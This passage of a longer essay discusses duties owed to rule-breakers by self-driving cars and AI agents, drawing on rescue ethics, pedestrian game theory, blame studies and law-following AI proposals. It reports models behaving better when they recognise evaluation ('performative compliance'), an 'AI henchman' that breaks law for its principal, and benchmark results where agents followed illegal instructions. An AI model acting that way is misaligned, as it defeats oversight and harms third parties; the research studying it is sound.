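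Fabre's own position is less protective. She considers a case in which Albert attacks Betty at a party, and Betty kills him although she could have left. Fabre leaves open whether the killing is justified overall, but she thinks it does not wrong Albert, because he could have called off the attack at each stage. That reason doesn't apply to a pedestrian who can no longer get out of the car's way. Fabre also agrees with Quong that Betty would have to pull Albert out if he fell into a lake during his attack and she could do so without unreasonable risk or hardship.

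### Transferred responsibility

The remaining argument concedes that the pedestrian has kept every right but denies that the car's operator has anything to answer for:

1. The pedestrian is fully responsible for the injury.
2. If one party is fully responsible for an injury, nobody else is responsible for it.
3. A party that is not responsible for an injury had no duty to prevent it.

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman attacked the second premise. He denied that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, so that one person's portion shrinks as another's grows, although talk of sharing suggests this. Suppose two people who have never met each put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink. Each is as responsible for the death as if they had acted alone, and neither is excused by what the other did.

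The car and the pedestrian differ from the poisoners, because neither the crossing nor the gentle braking would have caused the injury alone. Even if each party is therefore only partly responsible, the operator still bears some responsibility, and the amount doesn't depend on the pedestrian's guilt. If a gust of wind had blown the pedestrian into the road, the braking would have contributed just as much to the injury. Courts have to divide compensation into shares because the payments must add up to the loss, but responsibility doesn't have to add up to a fixed total.

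Whether the operator is responsible for failing to stop the car depends partly on whether it had a duty to stop, so the third premise can't settle the question of duty by assuming that the operator isn't responsible. People also have duties to deal with dangers they didn't create. A lifeguard, for example, has a duty to help a drowning swimmer even if the swimmer ignored the red flag.

### Easy rescue

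A stranger can have such a duty too. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He plainly ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. He offers two principles that would explain why. Under the more demanding one, we should prevent bad things whenever we can without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under the milder one, we should prevent very bad things when we can without sacrificing "anything morally significant".

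Singer argued that affluent people should give far more to famine relief, and much of the resistance concerns how much they would have to give up under the demanding principle. The milder principle is enough to require braking for a jaywalker, because a broken leg or a death is very bad and a jolt to the passenger has almost no moral significance.

Neither principle has a condition about fault, and it is hard to see how to add one. If the person in the pond were a student who had climbed a fence and ignored a warning sign, the passer-by should still wade in. Quong points out that prisoners rightly convicted of murder keep a claim to rescue from a prison fire, and Fabre agrees. Joseph and Pummer think that you must save a would-be killer who trips onto a trolley track if you can do so without sacrificing anything.

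### The motorist at the roadside

Some theories of justice appear to imply that careless people have no claim to help. One is luck egalitarianism, the view behind Kauppinen's distinction between a lost gamble and plain bad luck. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, imagines a driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. When the ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and has no insurance, they leave him to die by the road. Anderson argues that this would be just under Eric Rakowski's strict version of luck egalitarianism.

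She accepts that a sensible ambulance service would treat everyone and sort out fault afterwards. So she imagines the driver later, on a respirator in a hospital, after a hearing has found him at fault. Rakowski's theory still gives him no claim to further care. A car's poor knowledge of fault is a good reason for it to brake for everyone, but the hospital case suggests it isn't the only reason, since most people would want the driver's treatment to continue even when nobody doubts his fault.

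Fleurbaey (1995), in *Equal Opportunity or Equal Social Outcome?*, had made a similar objection using the example of Bert, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet despite his mother's warning and the law. Fleurbaey thinks that both Bert's responsibility and the size of his loss matter. Losing his motorcycle might be a fair result of his choice, but losing his life would be far out of proportion to it.

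Christiano (1999) replied within months that luck egalitarians need not accept Anderson's description of their view. Others have tried to show that it supports helping the driver. Knight (2015), in *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, assesses seven such attempts, including these:

- Some luck egalitarians add a guaranteed minimum for everybody, whatever they have chosen. Knight objects that this could require limitless spending on tiny improvements for one very ill person.
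- Kok-Chor Tan says that luck egalitarianism applies only once people's basic needs are met, and that humanitarian duties cover emergencies. Knight finds it implausible that a citizen's claim to cheap, life-saving treatment isn't a matter of justice.
- Knight himself would compensate people for bad luck even when they gambled. In his example, riding without a helmet is worth 10 units of well-being if nothing goes wrong and 9.9 on average. If Bert crashes, he should get enough help to bring him back to about 9.9, largely at the expense of people whose gambles turned out well.
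- Nobody knows for certain whether people are ever truly responsible for what they do. Knight thinks this uncertainty is a reason to treat even obvious fault as partly excused.

Knight's proposal about gambles fits jaywalking well. Most people who cross on red come to no harm, so the average harm is small. Fairness might require a jaywalker to bear that average harm, perhaps through a fine, but not a crushed leg because one crossing went badly.

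Another reason to protect imprudent people, according to Richard Arneson, is that foresight and willpower depend partly on genes and upbringing. Anderson replies that protecting people on such grounds amounts to telling them they are too stupid to run their own lives. She proposes helping them as equals instead. A car that brakes for everyone does this without judging anyone's competence.

These replies give different reasons for treating the driver, but none defends leaving him at the roadside. A luck egalitarian could still call helping him charity rather than justice, but even then it would be wrong to leave him there if helping took almost no money or effort. The debate is difficult mainly because years of medical care are expensive, and that problem doesn't arise with a hard stop.

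### Doing the harm or allowing it

Unlike the ambulance crew, who did not hit the driver, the car would itself hit the pedestrian. Fabre objects to describing a decision not to kill someone as a rescue, and her point applies here. A car that stops for a jaywalker is refraining from running them over, and people ordinarily have a much stronger duty to do that than to help someone.

Quong doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters when the person harmed is an attacker. He compares a case in which Betty can avoid killing Albert only by making some sacrifice with one in which she can save him from drowning by making the same sacrifice. He thinks she is required to sacrifice no more in the first case than in the second. Joseph and Pummer agree about these two cases because they think Albert has forfeited his ordinary right against defensive harm. A jaywalker who threatens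 nobody hasn't forfeited that right, so the distinction still matters in the jaywalker's case.

A purchasing agent that learns a supplier has stored solvent next to a heater has only a duty of rescue. Suppose the supplier who broke the rule works alone in the warehouse and is the only person in danger. The agent should still send a warning, because doing so takes almost no effort. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it therefore doesn't change the answer when prevention is this easy. It does affect how much more the agent would have to do if one warning weren't enough.

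### When prevention costs more

Every argument for protecting a rule-breaker supports braking sharply on a clear road. A long delay is a harder case. Suppose a drunk man has passed out across a narrow lane, and an ambulance will take forty minutes to reach him. A car that cannot get past must wait, because nobody may drive over him to save forty minutes.

Suppose instead that he is lying in the opposite lane, and the car could drive by or stop with its lights flashing to warn other traffic. Calling for help takes almost no effort, so even Singer's milder principle requires it. That principle would also require the passenger to wait forty minutes if they would only miss a television programme, which isn't morally significant, but probably not if they would miss a job interview. The demanding principle would require missing the interview too, because an interview is not comparable in importance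 to a life. The humanitarian right falls between these two principles. It requires a modest sacrifice, which might include forty minutes but probably not a whole day.

An injury to the passenger brings out the difference between McMahan and Quong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who can either push his attacker off a ledge, breaking the attacker's leg, or jump and break his own arm. Most people think he may push, even though a broken leg is worse. McMahan and others explain this by giving less weight to harm that falls on a liable person. If *h* is that harm, *w* its reduced weight and *c* the cost to the innocent person of preventing it, the innocent person should accept the cost when

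*c* < *wh*

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a jaywalker counts as threatening the passenger when only a violent stop can save the jaywalker. Let death count as 1,000 units of harm, a broken wrist as 20 and a stiff neck as 2. These numbers are invented. The passenger should accept a stiff neck to save the jaywalker's life unless *w*, the relative weight given to harm to the jaywalker, is 0.002 or less, and a broken wrist unless *w* is 0.02 or less. Crossing on red could hardly reduce the value of someone's life to a fiftieth of its usual value. If the jaywalker would also suffer only a stiff neck, any *w* below 1 would favour the passenger.

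Quong's theory instead sets a limit on the burden a person must accept. The passenger must accept a stiff neck to save a life. The humanitarian right probably doesn't require accepting a broken wrist, so a person who had forfeited their ordinary right would have no further claim. The two theories therefore agree about small burdens but may disagree about moderate ones. Quong also denies that a person's fault lowers the limit.

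Fabre thinks fault does matter, and gives the example of a man who swims in a stormy sea after Betty urged him not to. She can save him in one of two ways, and the way that is a little easier on her hurts him a little more. If the harder way were the only one, she would have to use it. Since she has a choice, Fabre thinks she may take the easier way because he was reckless. On this view, a car might be allowed to spare its passenger a stiff neck by stopping slightly less sharply if the only result were a bruise for the reckless pedestrian, but it would not be allowed to let the pedestrian die.

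The last case is a man who walks in front of self-driving cars every morning because he knows they will stop. Suppose he delays five cars by 20 seconds each on 250 days a year. That comes to about seven hours, spread over 1,250 journeys. The total doesn't justify hitting him, because each car can avoid doing so by stopping for 20 seconds. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* raises the worry that helping negligent people case by case invites them to take advantage. Whether many pedestrians would do so is an empirical question, but a city can fine this man without letting a car injure him.

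Something is still wrong with his demand that the cars stop. Fabre discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a kidnapper who tells a child's parents that it is up to them whether the child lives, since they can pay the ransom. Perhaps they should pay, but the kidnapper can't claim that they owe it to him, because he makes the payment necessary. The man in the road likewise makes it necessary for the cars to stop, since he could stay on the pavement. He has no grounds to complain if the company sounds a horn, reports him to the police or sues him for the delays, and it need not reroute its cars to suit him. But as Fabre notes about attackers, this reasoning applies only while the person can still stop. Once a car is too close for the man to get out of the way, whether he is hit depends on the car.

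A software agent that allows harm but does not cause it can eventually do less to prevent it. If a supplier comes to rely on a customer's purchasing agent to catch its safety failures, the agent does not have to spend an hour a day reading the supplier's records. The customer can report the supplier to a regulator or end the contract. If the agent then happens to read that the solvent is next to the heater again, it should still send a warning.

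## How people judge and respond to machines that protect rule-breakers

If pedestrians learn that a car will always stop for them, more may cross on red. A company could then argue that a less forgiving car would keep traffic moving and might prevent injuries. This argument depends on how people behave, which economists, engineers and psychologists have studied. Psychologists have also asked whom people blame after a crash, and whom they would want a car to spare if it had to hit someone.

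### Crossing the road as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves they crash. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to pedestrians and cars. Both want to go first, but the pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision. The driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere, so pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority. With an automated car that reliably stops, they can step out and expect it to yield, as long as it has room to brake.

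Suppose crossing early is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit costs 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the car fails to stop and hits the pedestrian, crossing pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 > 0

If crossing safely is worth 1, being hit is worth −1,000 and waiting is worth 0, a pedestrian does better on average by stepping out when *p*, the chance that the vehicle fails to stop, is below about 1 in 1,000. With a human driver who fails to stop 1 time in 100, the average result of stepping out is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the pedestrian waits. With a car that fails 1 time in 10,000, the average is 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, so the pedestrian crosses.

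The result depends heavily on the assumption that being hit is 1,000 times as bad as waiting. If waiting takes 20 seconds, 1,000 waits add up to about five and a half hours, and most people would give up much more than that to avoid a serious injury. If being hit is instead 1,000,000 times as bad as waiting, crossing is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 1 in a million, and even the car that fails 1 time in 10,000 is a deterrent. On those figures almost nobody should step out in front of a human driver, yet people do it every day. They may misjudge the risk, or choose a gap that they think is long enough. The model is therefore better for predicting how behaviour will change than how many people will cross.

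Millard-Ball thinks that cyclists and other drivers could take advantage of automated cars too. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises three possible outcomes from his research. Pedestrians might take over city centres, governments might hold them back with barriers and fines, or people might keep driving themselves because automated cars were too slow. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out an important condition in his analysis, which is that while human drivers share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell which cars are automated still has a reason to wait.

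Some of the behaviour he predicts would not break any rule. A pedestrian who crosses at an unmarked crosswalk, where the traffic code requires the car to stop, is only using a right of way that human drivers often ignore. Crossing this way would slow traffic, but a company can hardly call it abuse.

### How a duty to brake affects the pedestrian's care

Economists had studied a similar problem in the tort doctrine of last clear chance. They asked whether a duty on the party who acts second makes the party who acts first less careful.

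Suppose again that the pedestrian loses 1 by waiting, that an injury is a loss of 1,000, and that the people in the car lose 2 from a hard stop. The total loss is smallest if the pedestrian waits. Once the pedestrian is in the road, though, the car should stop, because a loss of 2 is better than a loss of 1,000. If the pedestrian never has to bear the loss from the stop, they will cross, and the total loss will be 2 instead of 1. Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, reaches this conclusion in a more general model. When the law makes injurers allow for victims' carelessness, victims take too little care and injurers have to take more.

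Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, showed when liability rules avoid this problem. In his basic model, both parties behave optimally under rules that lead the second party to do so when, and only when, the first has. He found that this may not hold in an extended version of the model. The basic result suggests that pedestrians would wait if they knew that cars took proper care only around people who had waited. This threat harms nobody as long as everyone responds to it, because then nobody steps out. But some people will always step out, including small children and people who misread the signal, and the threat would then have to be carried out against them.

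Donald Wittman proposed a different solution in 1981, which Visscher explains. The careless party pays for the extra precautions the other party has to take and for any loss that still occurs. If the other party fails to take those precautions, it pays for the injury instead. In the example, a pedestrian who steps out owes 2 for the hard stop, which is more than the 1 they save, so they wait. If they step out anyway, the car still brakes, because otherwise its operator would owe 1,000.

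Suing a pedestrian for the cost of every hard stop would be impractical, and tort law generally gives no claim unless someone has suffered a loss. Wittman therefore looked to criminal law, where a fine could reflect the burden the violation puts on others. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, give another reason to prefer fines when either of two parties could prevent an accident. If neither knows what prevention would cost the other, each may do too little, because care by one also reduces the other's risk of having to pay. A fine avoids this problem because it applies to careless conduct whether or not an accident follows. But their comparison assumes an ideal regulator and leaves out problems such as industry influence.

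Visscher's worry about incentives applies to people who could easily have taken more care and chose not to. A small child can do little to be more careful, and even careful adults have lapses of attention, so protecting them does little to encourage carelessness.

His model also assumes that money can fully compensate the victim, which implies that pedestrians have no reason to avoid a broken leg as long as somebody else pays. Real pedestrians want to avoid injury even if they would be compensated, so a right to compensation probably encourages less jaywalking than the model implies. A car that reliably stops could encourage jaywalking more than compensation does, because it removes most of the danger.

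### What people do in front of automated cars

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, used virtual reality to compare jaywalking in front of automated cars and human drivers. They asked 36 people to deliver pizzas across a busy street. Participants could jaywalk through a gap in the traffic or wait to cross safely and legally, and they earned more by being quick. The researchers told them that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. They estimated from 860 crossing decisions that participants had a 73 per cent chance of jaywalking in front of an automated car and a 26 per cent chance in front of a human driver.

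The difference nearly disappeared when the risks were similar. Participants could signal to human drivers, who agreed to stop half the time. When the analysis included only the human drivers whom participants had signalled to stop, the estimates were 72 per cent for those drivers and 71 per cent for automated cars. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the risk of a crash, as Millard-Ball's model predicts. But the experiment probably exaggerates how many people would cross a real street, because nobody could get hurt and participants knew exactly how the cars would behave.

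It also cannot show whether people feel freer to take advantage of a machine than of a person, because a pedestrian who crosses after a driver has agreed to stop is not taking advantage of anyone. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, using a game played for money. The first player could either secure 30 points for each player or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

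In the United States, 75 per cent of second players shared the points with a human who had trusted them, but only 34 per cent shared with an AI. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Americans who exploited the AI also reported much less guilt than Japanese participants who did the same. In some countries, then, guilt may do less to stop people from exploiting a machine than a person, and a supplier might be more willing to take advantage of an AI purchasing agent than of a human buyer. The comparison is less clear on the road, because a self-driving car may be carrying passengers, and pedestrians may feel differently about delaying them.

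In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed. Its software did not always yield. At each moment it chose between full and half speed, with probabilities taken from a version of the game of chicken in which players make a series of decisions as they approach each other. A person on board could cut the power in an emergency.

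Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the encounters in which they and the vehicle were in conflict. The researchers moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, so the figure doesn't measure what share of people would push in front of a car. The three emergency stops are more informative, because all the participants involved said that they had deliberately tested the person with the switch and would have been less aggressive without that protection. A few people seem to take more risks when they know they are protected, at least at a speed where a collision would do little harm.

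Soni and Fox estimated from the participants' choices that the participants treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. In real traffic, the researchers would expect people to treat a collision as being as bad as losing something like millions of seconds. They suggest that the low speed, the emergency switch and the discomfort of a near miss explain the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people bargain with a vehicle over who goes first than of how much danger they would accept from a fast one.

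There is less evidence from ordinary streets. Şahin and colleagues cite a field study in which a hidden human drove a car that looked driverless. Some people obstructed it, and some stepped in front of it on purpose. But in a 2025 survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians said they would be more cautious around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones in two of three situations. Their behavior may differ from their answers after they have watched the cars stop for months. None of these studies compares crossings on the same streets before and after automated cars arrived, which would be the best test.

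Automated cars also don't always yield as Millard-Ball's model assumes. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the company's cars often drove past a journalist as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Wall Street Journal, 2025), Waymo's Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A car can be assertive by moving off promptly once a pedestrian has passed, but one that doesn't yield at a marked crosswalk takes priority from people who are following the rules, which does nothing to discourage those who break them.

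### More violations need not mean more injuries

Even if reliable cars do invite jaywalking, each crossing in front of them is much less dangerous. Suppose 100 people want to cross early. Using the estimates from the virtual street, 26 would step out in front of human drivers and 73 in front of automated cars. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the expected numbers of people hit are

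26 × 1/100 = 0.26 and 73 × 1/10,000 = 0.0073

The automated cars would hit about 1/36 as many people, even though almost three times as many stepped into the road. Violations would have to increase a hundredfold to cancel out the cars' better braking. The failure rates are invented, but a company worried about encouraging jaywalkers needs to make this comparison with real rates.

Waymo's record gives no sign that exploitation has cancelled out its cars' advantages. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police. The comparison doesn't show how often people stepped out in front of the cars, but it suggests that any increase has not made the cars more dangerous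 overall than human drivers.

The more likely harm from exploitation is delay. If pedestrians hold up a full bus every few metres, the passengers have a legitimate complaint, and a city may reasonably want to intervene.

### Deterrence without the threat of injury

A city can deter people from crossing on red without making it dangerous. In the example, crossing early is worth 1. If the police catch 1 jaywalker in 50, any fine above 50 makes the average penalty larger than the gain, even if the car always stops. Wittman's proposal would require the fine to cover the harm of 2 that each hard stop does to the people in the car, so it would have to be 100, which is still only a tenth of the harm of being hit.

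The virtual-reality experiment suggests that enforcement can reduce jaywalking. When a police officer was present, the estimated chance of jaywalking fell from 38 to 16 per cent overall, and by 36 percentage points in front of automated cars. The overall chance rose by 33 points when someone else had started to cross, so jaywalking may spread if a city does nothing about it.

A court can cancel an unfair ticket or excuse someone who was fleeing an attacker, but nobody can undo the harm of injuring someone with a car to deter others. Fines do have their own problems, including the unequal enforcement of jaywalking laws in several American cities.

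Cities can also change how their roads are designed. Millard-Ball describes one approach that keeps traffic fast by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and enforcing the law more strictly, and another that gives more streets to pedestrians and moves drop-offs to the edge of busy districts. A city could also shorten the wait at red signals, which would reduce the benefit of crossing early. If it gives pedestrians priority on a street, crossing there is no longer a violation.

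To use injury as a deterrent, a company would have to let its cars hit some people they could have avoided. Suppose it made its cars ignore a pedestrian 1 time in 500, which is enough to deter anyone who follows the calculation in the example. If 10,000 people a year stepped out despite the threat, the cars would hit about 20 of them instead of 1. The extra victims would probably include many children, drunk people and others who never made the calculation. The company would also have to publicise its policy, because people must know about a risk to be deterred by it.

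Soni and Fox propose a milder kind of pressure, in which a vehicle discourages people from always pushing in front by coming uncomfortably close, so that it rarely or never needs to risk a collision. A delivery robot at walking pace could edge forward while remaining able to stop. This would be reckless for a car at 50 km/h, which should sound its horn and brake.

### Whom people blame after a crash

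Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most cases, one driver operated the car and a second could step in to correct a mistake. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine and which of them made an error.

When the first driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian, people mainly blamed the second. They blamed a machine about as much as a human. When the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, both made a mistake, and a machine that shared control with a human got less blame. On a 100-point scale, a machine driver received an average rating of 57 if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases.

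The Uber crash in Tempe followed the second pattern, since neither the software nor the human operator reacted in time. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. Their decision doesn't prove that they shared the bias, because they had to apply criminal law. Awad and colleagues worry that juries might share it. If juries blame the nearest human too readily, lawsuits will give manufacturers too little reason to fix their software, and direct regulation may work better.

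People can also blame someone who had no control over the car. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants, comparing passengers in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis after identical injuries to a pedestrian. Participants held the passengers in driverless cars more responsible and expected them to have foreseen what might happen, even though they did not think these passengers had more control over the driving. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would call some of this blame unfair.

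These experiments varied who was driving or riding in the car, not whether the pedestrian was crossing legally. People blame a machine less when a human co-driver makes a mistake, but they may not blame it less when it hits a jaywalker, because a co-driver's job is to prevent the crash and a pedestrian has no such job. Researchers could test this by describing the same avoidable crash to two groups and changing only the colour of the pedestrian's signal.

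### Lawful pedestrians in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, did vary whether people were breaking the law. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should kill. The groups could differ in nine ways, including their size, their members' ages and whether they were crossing legally. In 2018, researchers again led by Awad published an analysis of about 40 million decisions. Averaged over the other differences, participants were about 35 percentage points more likely to spare a group if it was crossing legally than if it was crossing illegally.

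If every choice had been between a lawful group and an unlawful one, people would have spared the lawful group about 68 times in 100. This preference was substantial, though smaller than the gap of about 51 points in favour of saving more lives. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, possibly because jaywalking is more common there and less often punished.

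The result is relevant to Kauppinen's view that whoever created a danger should bear it, because many people share the intuition that if a car must kill somebody, breaking the rules counts against a person. It is much less relevant to a pedestrian who crosses on red 40 m ahead of a car with working brakes, because the experiment did not let anyone choose to stop.

A forced choice shows which group someone prefers to save, but not how much less they value the other. Suppose a person values a lawful pedestrian's life at 1,000 and a jaywalker's at 990. If they had to choose, they would save the lawful pedestrian every time, and the gap would be 100 percentage points. But if a hard stop caused a passenger harm that they rated at 1 on the same scale, they would want the car to stop for either pedestrian, even if they valued the jaywalker's life at only 500.

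Awad and colleagues' blame experiments provide some evidence that people judge crashes differently when harm is unavoidable. When a car under shared control could have avoided the pedestrian, the driver who wrongly intervened received about 60 points more blame than the one who had been on a safe course. In another experiment, the car had to hit either one person or five, and wrongly choosing to hit the five added only about 12 points. Machines also no longer received less blame when both drivers made mistakes. Results from dilemmas are therefore a poor guide even to how the public would judge an avoidable crash.

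### What public opinion can justify

Surveys help predict how juries, customers and voters will react. They can also help a legislature choose among morally acceptable policies, such as different pedestrian waiting times at a signal. A strong and widespread intuition may also reveal a consideration that philosophers have missed.

A popular policy can still be wrong. In the Moral Machine, people favoured those of higher social status almost as strongly as they favoured lawful pedestrians, but few people would accept that as a reason to program cars to protect executives before homeless people. Anyone who relies on the preference for lawful pedestrians therefore needs a separate argument for why lawfulness should count and status should not. The participants were also volunteers who found the website, so they did not represent the public in any country.

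Opinions can also matter because people act on them. If many pedestrians believe that automated cars will stop, some will step into the road because they expect it. A company that has encouraged this belief by advertising its cars as safe then has an additional reason to make them stop, and should clearly warn the public about situations in which they cannot.

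## What AI agents are designed to do when another party breaks a rule

Companies use AI agents to place orders, pay invoices, negotiate prices and write software. The suppliers, customers and contractors these agents deal with sometimes miss deadlines, ignore procedures or breach contracts, and may themselves suffer the resulting loss. An agent can often prevent that loss by sending a message. Lawyers have proposed standards for what an agent should do in these cases, and AI developers have published their own.

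### A payment to a closed account

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The manufacturer's contract with a supplier requires invoices to come through an online portal. Under the contract, the manufacturer has paid on time if it sends the money by the due date to the account named on the invoice. The supplier breaks the portal rule by emailing a $60,000 invoice that names an account the supplier has closed. The agent can tell that the account is closed from an old letter in the manufacturer's files, but the letter doesn't give the new account.

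The supplier mentions in its email that it will lose a $40,000 deposit on a machine unless it gets the money to complete the purchase by Friday. If the agent pays as instructed, the bank will return the money, but not before Friday. Assume that paying is lawful and that the manufacturer gains nothing if the payment fails. The agent could instead write one line to the supplier: "This account appears to be closed. Which one should we use?"

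A careful payments clerk would have another reason to ask, because odd bank details on an emailed invoice are a common sign of fraud. The clerk would write to a contact already on file instead of replying to the email. If the agent has confirmed that the invoice is genuine, only the supplier's interests are at stake. The agent's position is then somewhere between a driver's and an onlooker's, because it sends the payment but the supplier's own mistake stops the money from arriving.

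### Loyal agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. The paper compares two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" treats the law as a set of risks and breaks it whenever doing so would benefit its principal on balance. It may still obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. A law-following AI refuses to act illegally even if its principal orders it to and nobody would find out.

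O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They don't call for perfect obedience to every law, and would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest when the agents do the work of government officials, and are unsure when the law should require this elsewhere. The law would impose duties on agents without giving them rights. People who deploy agents would also have duties, such as taking reasonable care and not knowingly using an agent that breaks the law. In high-stakes settings, they might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

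Legal alignment, a broader research programme, aims to design AI systems that operate by legal rules, principles and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system could follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human, whether or not they legally bind it. A system used in medical diagnosis would meet the legal standard of care for that work. By the same reasoning, a payments agent would take as much care as a reasonably competent clerk.

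This standard may not help the supplier much. Negligence law mainly protects people against injury and damage to property, and courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant accepted some responsibility for preventing it. The contract also specifies where the manufacturer should send the money. A law-following agent could therefore pay and say nothing. An AI henchman might do the same, or might send the query because its principal wants to keep a useful supplier in business. The difference between the two agents matters a great deal if the principal orders a fraud, but it offers little protection to someone whose loss the law permits.

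Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", so they don't claim that obeying the law is all an agent should do. On their view, silence might meet that minimum, and the developer or the principal would need a further standard to decide whether the agent should ask.

Even the minimum depends on which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects are. Suppose the manufacturer is in Texas, the supplier in Munich and the server in Dublin. Under Germany's civil code, a contract may oblige each party to take account of the other's interests, so the supplier could argue that the manufacturer had to mention the closed account. Most international contracts specify which law governs them, so an agent could often look this up, but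 a developer can't settle it for every contract in advance.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could give agents duties without making them legal persons. In Spain, a community of property owners isn't a legal person, but people can sue it in its own name. Regulators could similarly require an agent to have a fund from which to pay fines and damages. Hernandez Delgado doubts the claim that it is easier to align an AI system with the law than with human values.

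One difficulty is whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained to satisfy the wording may act in a way that the wording allows but that defeats the rule's purpose. In the payments case, the contract's clause on invoices lets the manufacturer rely on the account details it receives, so that it isn't blamed for a supplier's errors. An agent could treat the clause as permission to send money to an account it has good reason to think is closed. To avoid this, it would have to understand what the clause is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral and social reasoning, so aligning a system with the spirit of the law becomes a form of value alignment after all.

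That is partly right, but working out a rule's purpose is a narrower task than deciding what would be best overall. A court that asks why a contract includes an invoice clause can consult the rest of the contract, the parties' past dealings and earlier cases. These sources may not settle the question, but they rule out many interpretations a judge might personally prefer. Kolt and colleagues treat methods of legal interpretation as a separate resource for AI systems, partly because rules always leave some situations unaddressed.

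Hernandez Delgado's other objection is that training an agent to obey the law could produce "performative compliance", in which it obeys during tests and breaks the law once oversight weakens. Experiments have shown that some models recognise when researchers are evaluating them and behave better as a result. The objection applies equally to training an agent to follow moral standards. Hernandez Delgado proposes tests designed to catch performative compliance, together with continued monitoring and limits on what deployed agents can do. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that democratically made law is still a more legitimate standard than a company's own values, which is a reason to choose it but doesn't make an agent any more likely to obey it.

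### Tests of whether agents obey the law

The Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, built a test called LARA. It places an AI agent in a simulated business where the agent can send emails, manage customer records, browse the web and make phone calls. Each of the ten original scenarios involves a provision of the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. The agent receives instructions that might be harmless elsewhere but that would break the law if followed here. In one scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A panel of AI judges then reads the transcript, and the agent passes if it refused the prohibited action.

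The Aithos Foundation's *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports that 18 models complied with EU law in between 14 and 56 per cent of cases. The models had not been told to follow EU law, so the researchers ran the tests again with instructions that named the jurisdiction, included the relevant legal text and gave examples of the exact breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31 to 44 per cent, and the best model reached about 70 per cent.

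The researchers also compared the models' behaviour with their developers' usage policies. The share of runs in which a model did something its developer prohibits ranged from 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.3. These figures are less reliable than the legal ones, because the policies are vague and no lawyer checked the AI judges' decisions. Most of the policies also cover how customers may use a model rather than how the model itself should behave.

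A reader commented that the report's title misleadingly suggests that agents break the law on their own initiative, when in nearly all the scenarios the company using the agent tells it to do something illegal. Another reader replied that such conflicts are realistic, since a legal department might tell an agent to obey EU law while the marketing department asks for something that breaks it. Both points are fair. The results show that agents often follow a specific instruction to break the law over a general one to obey it, but they don't show how often agents break the law when nobody has asked them to. Some of the provisions are broad enough that a well-meaning employee could break them without realising it. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, for example, could cover a manager's request for a summary of how engaged the team seems.

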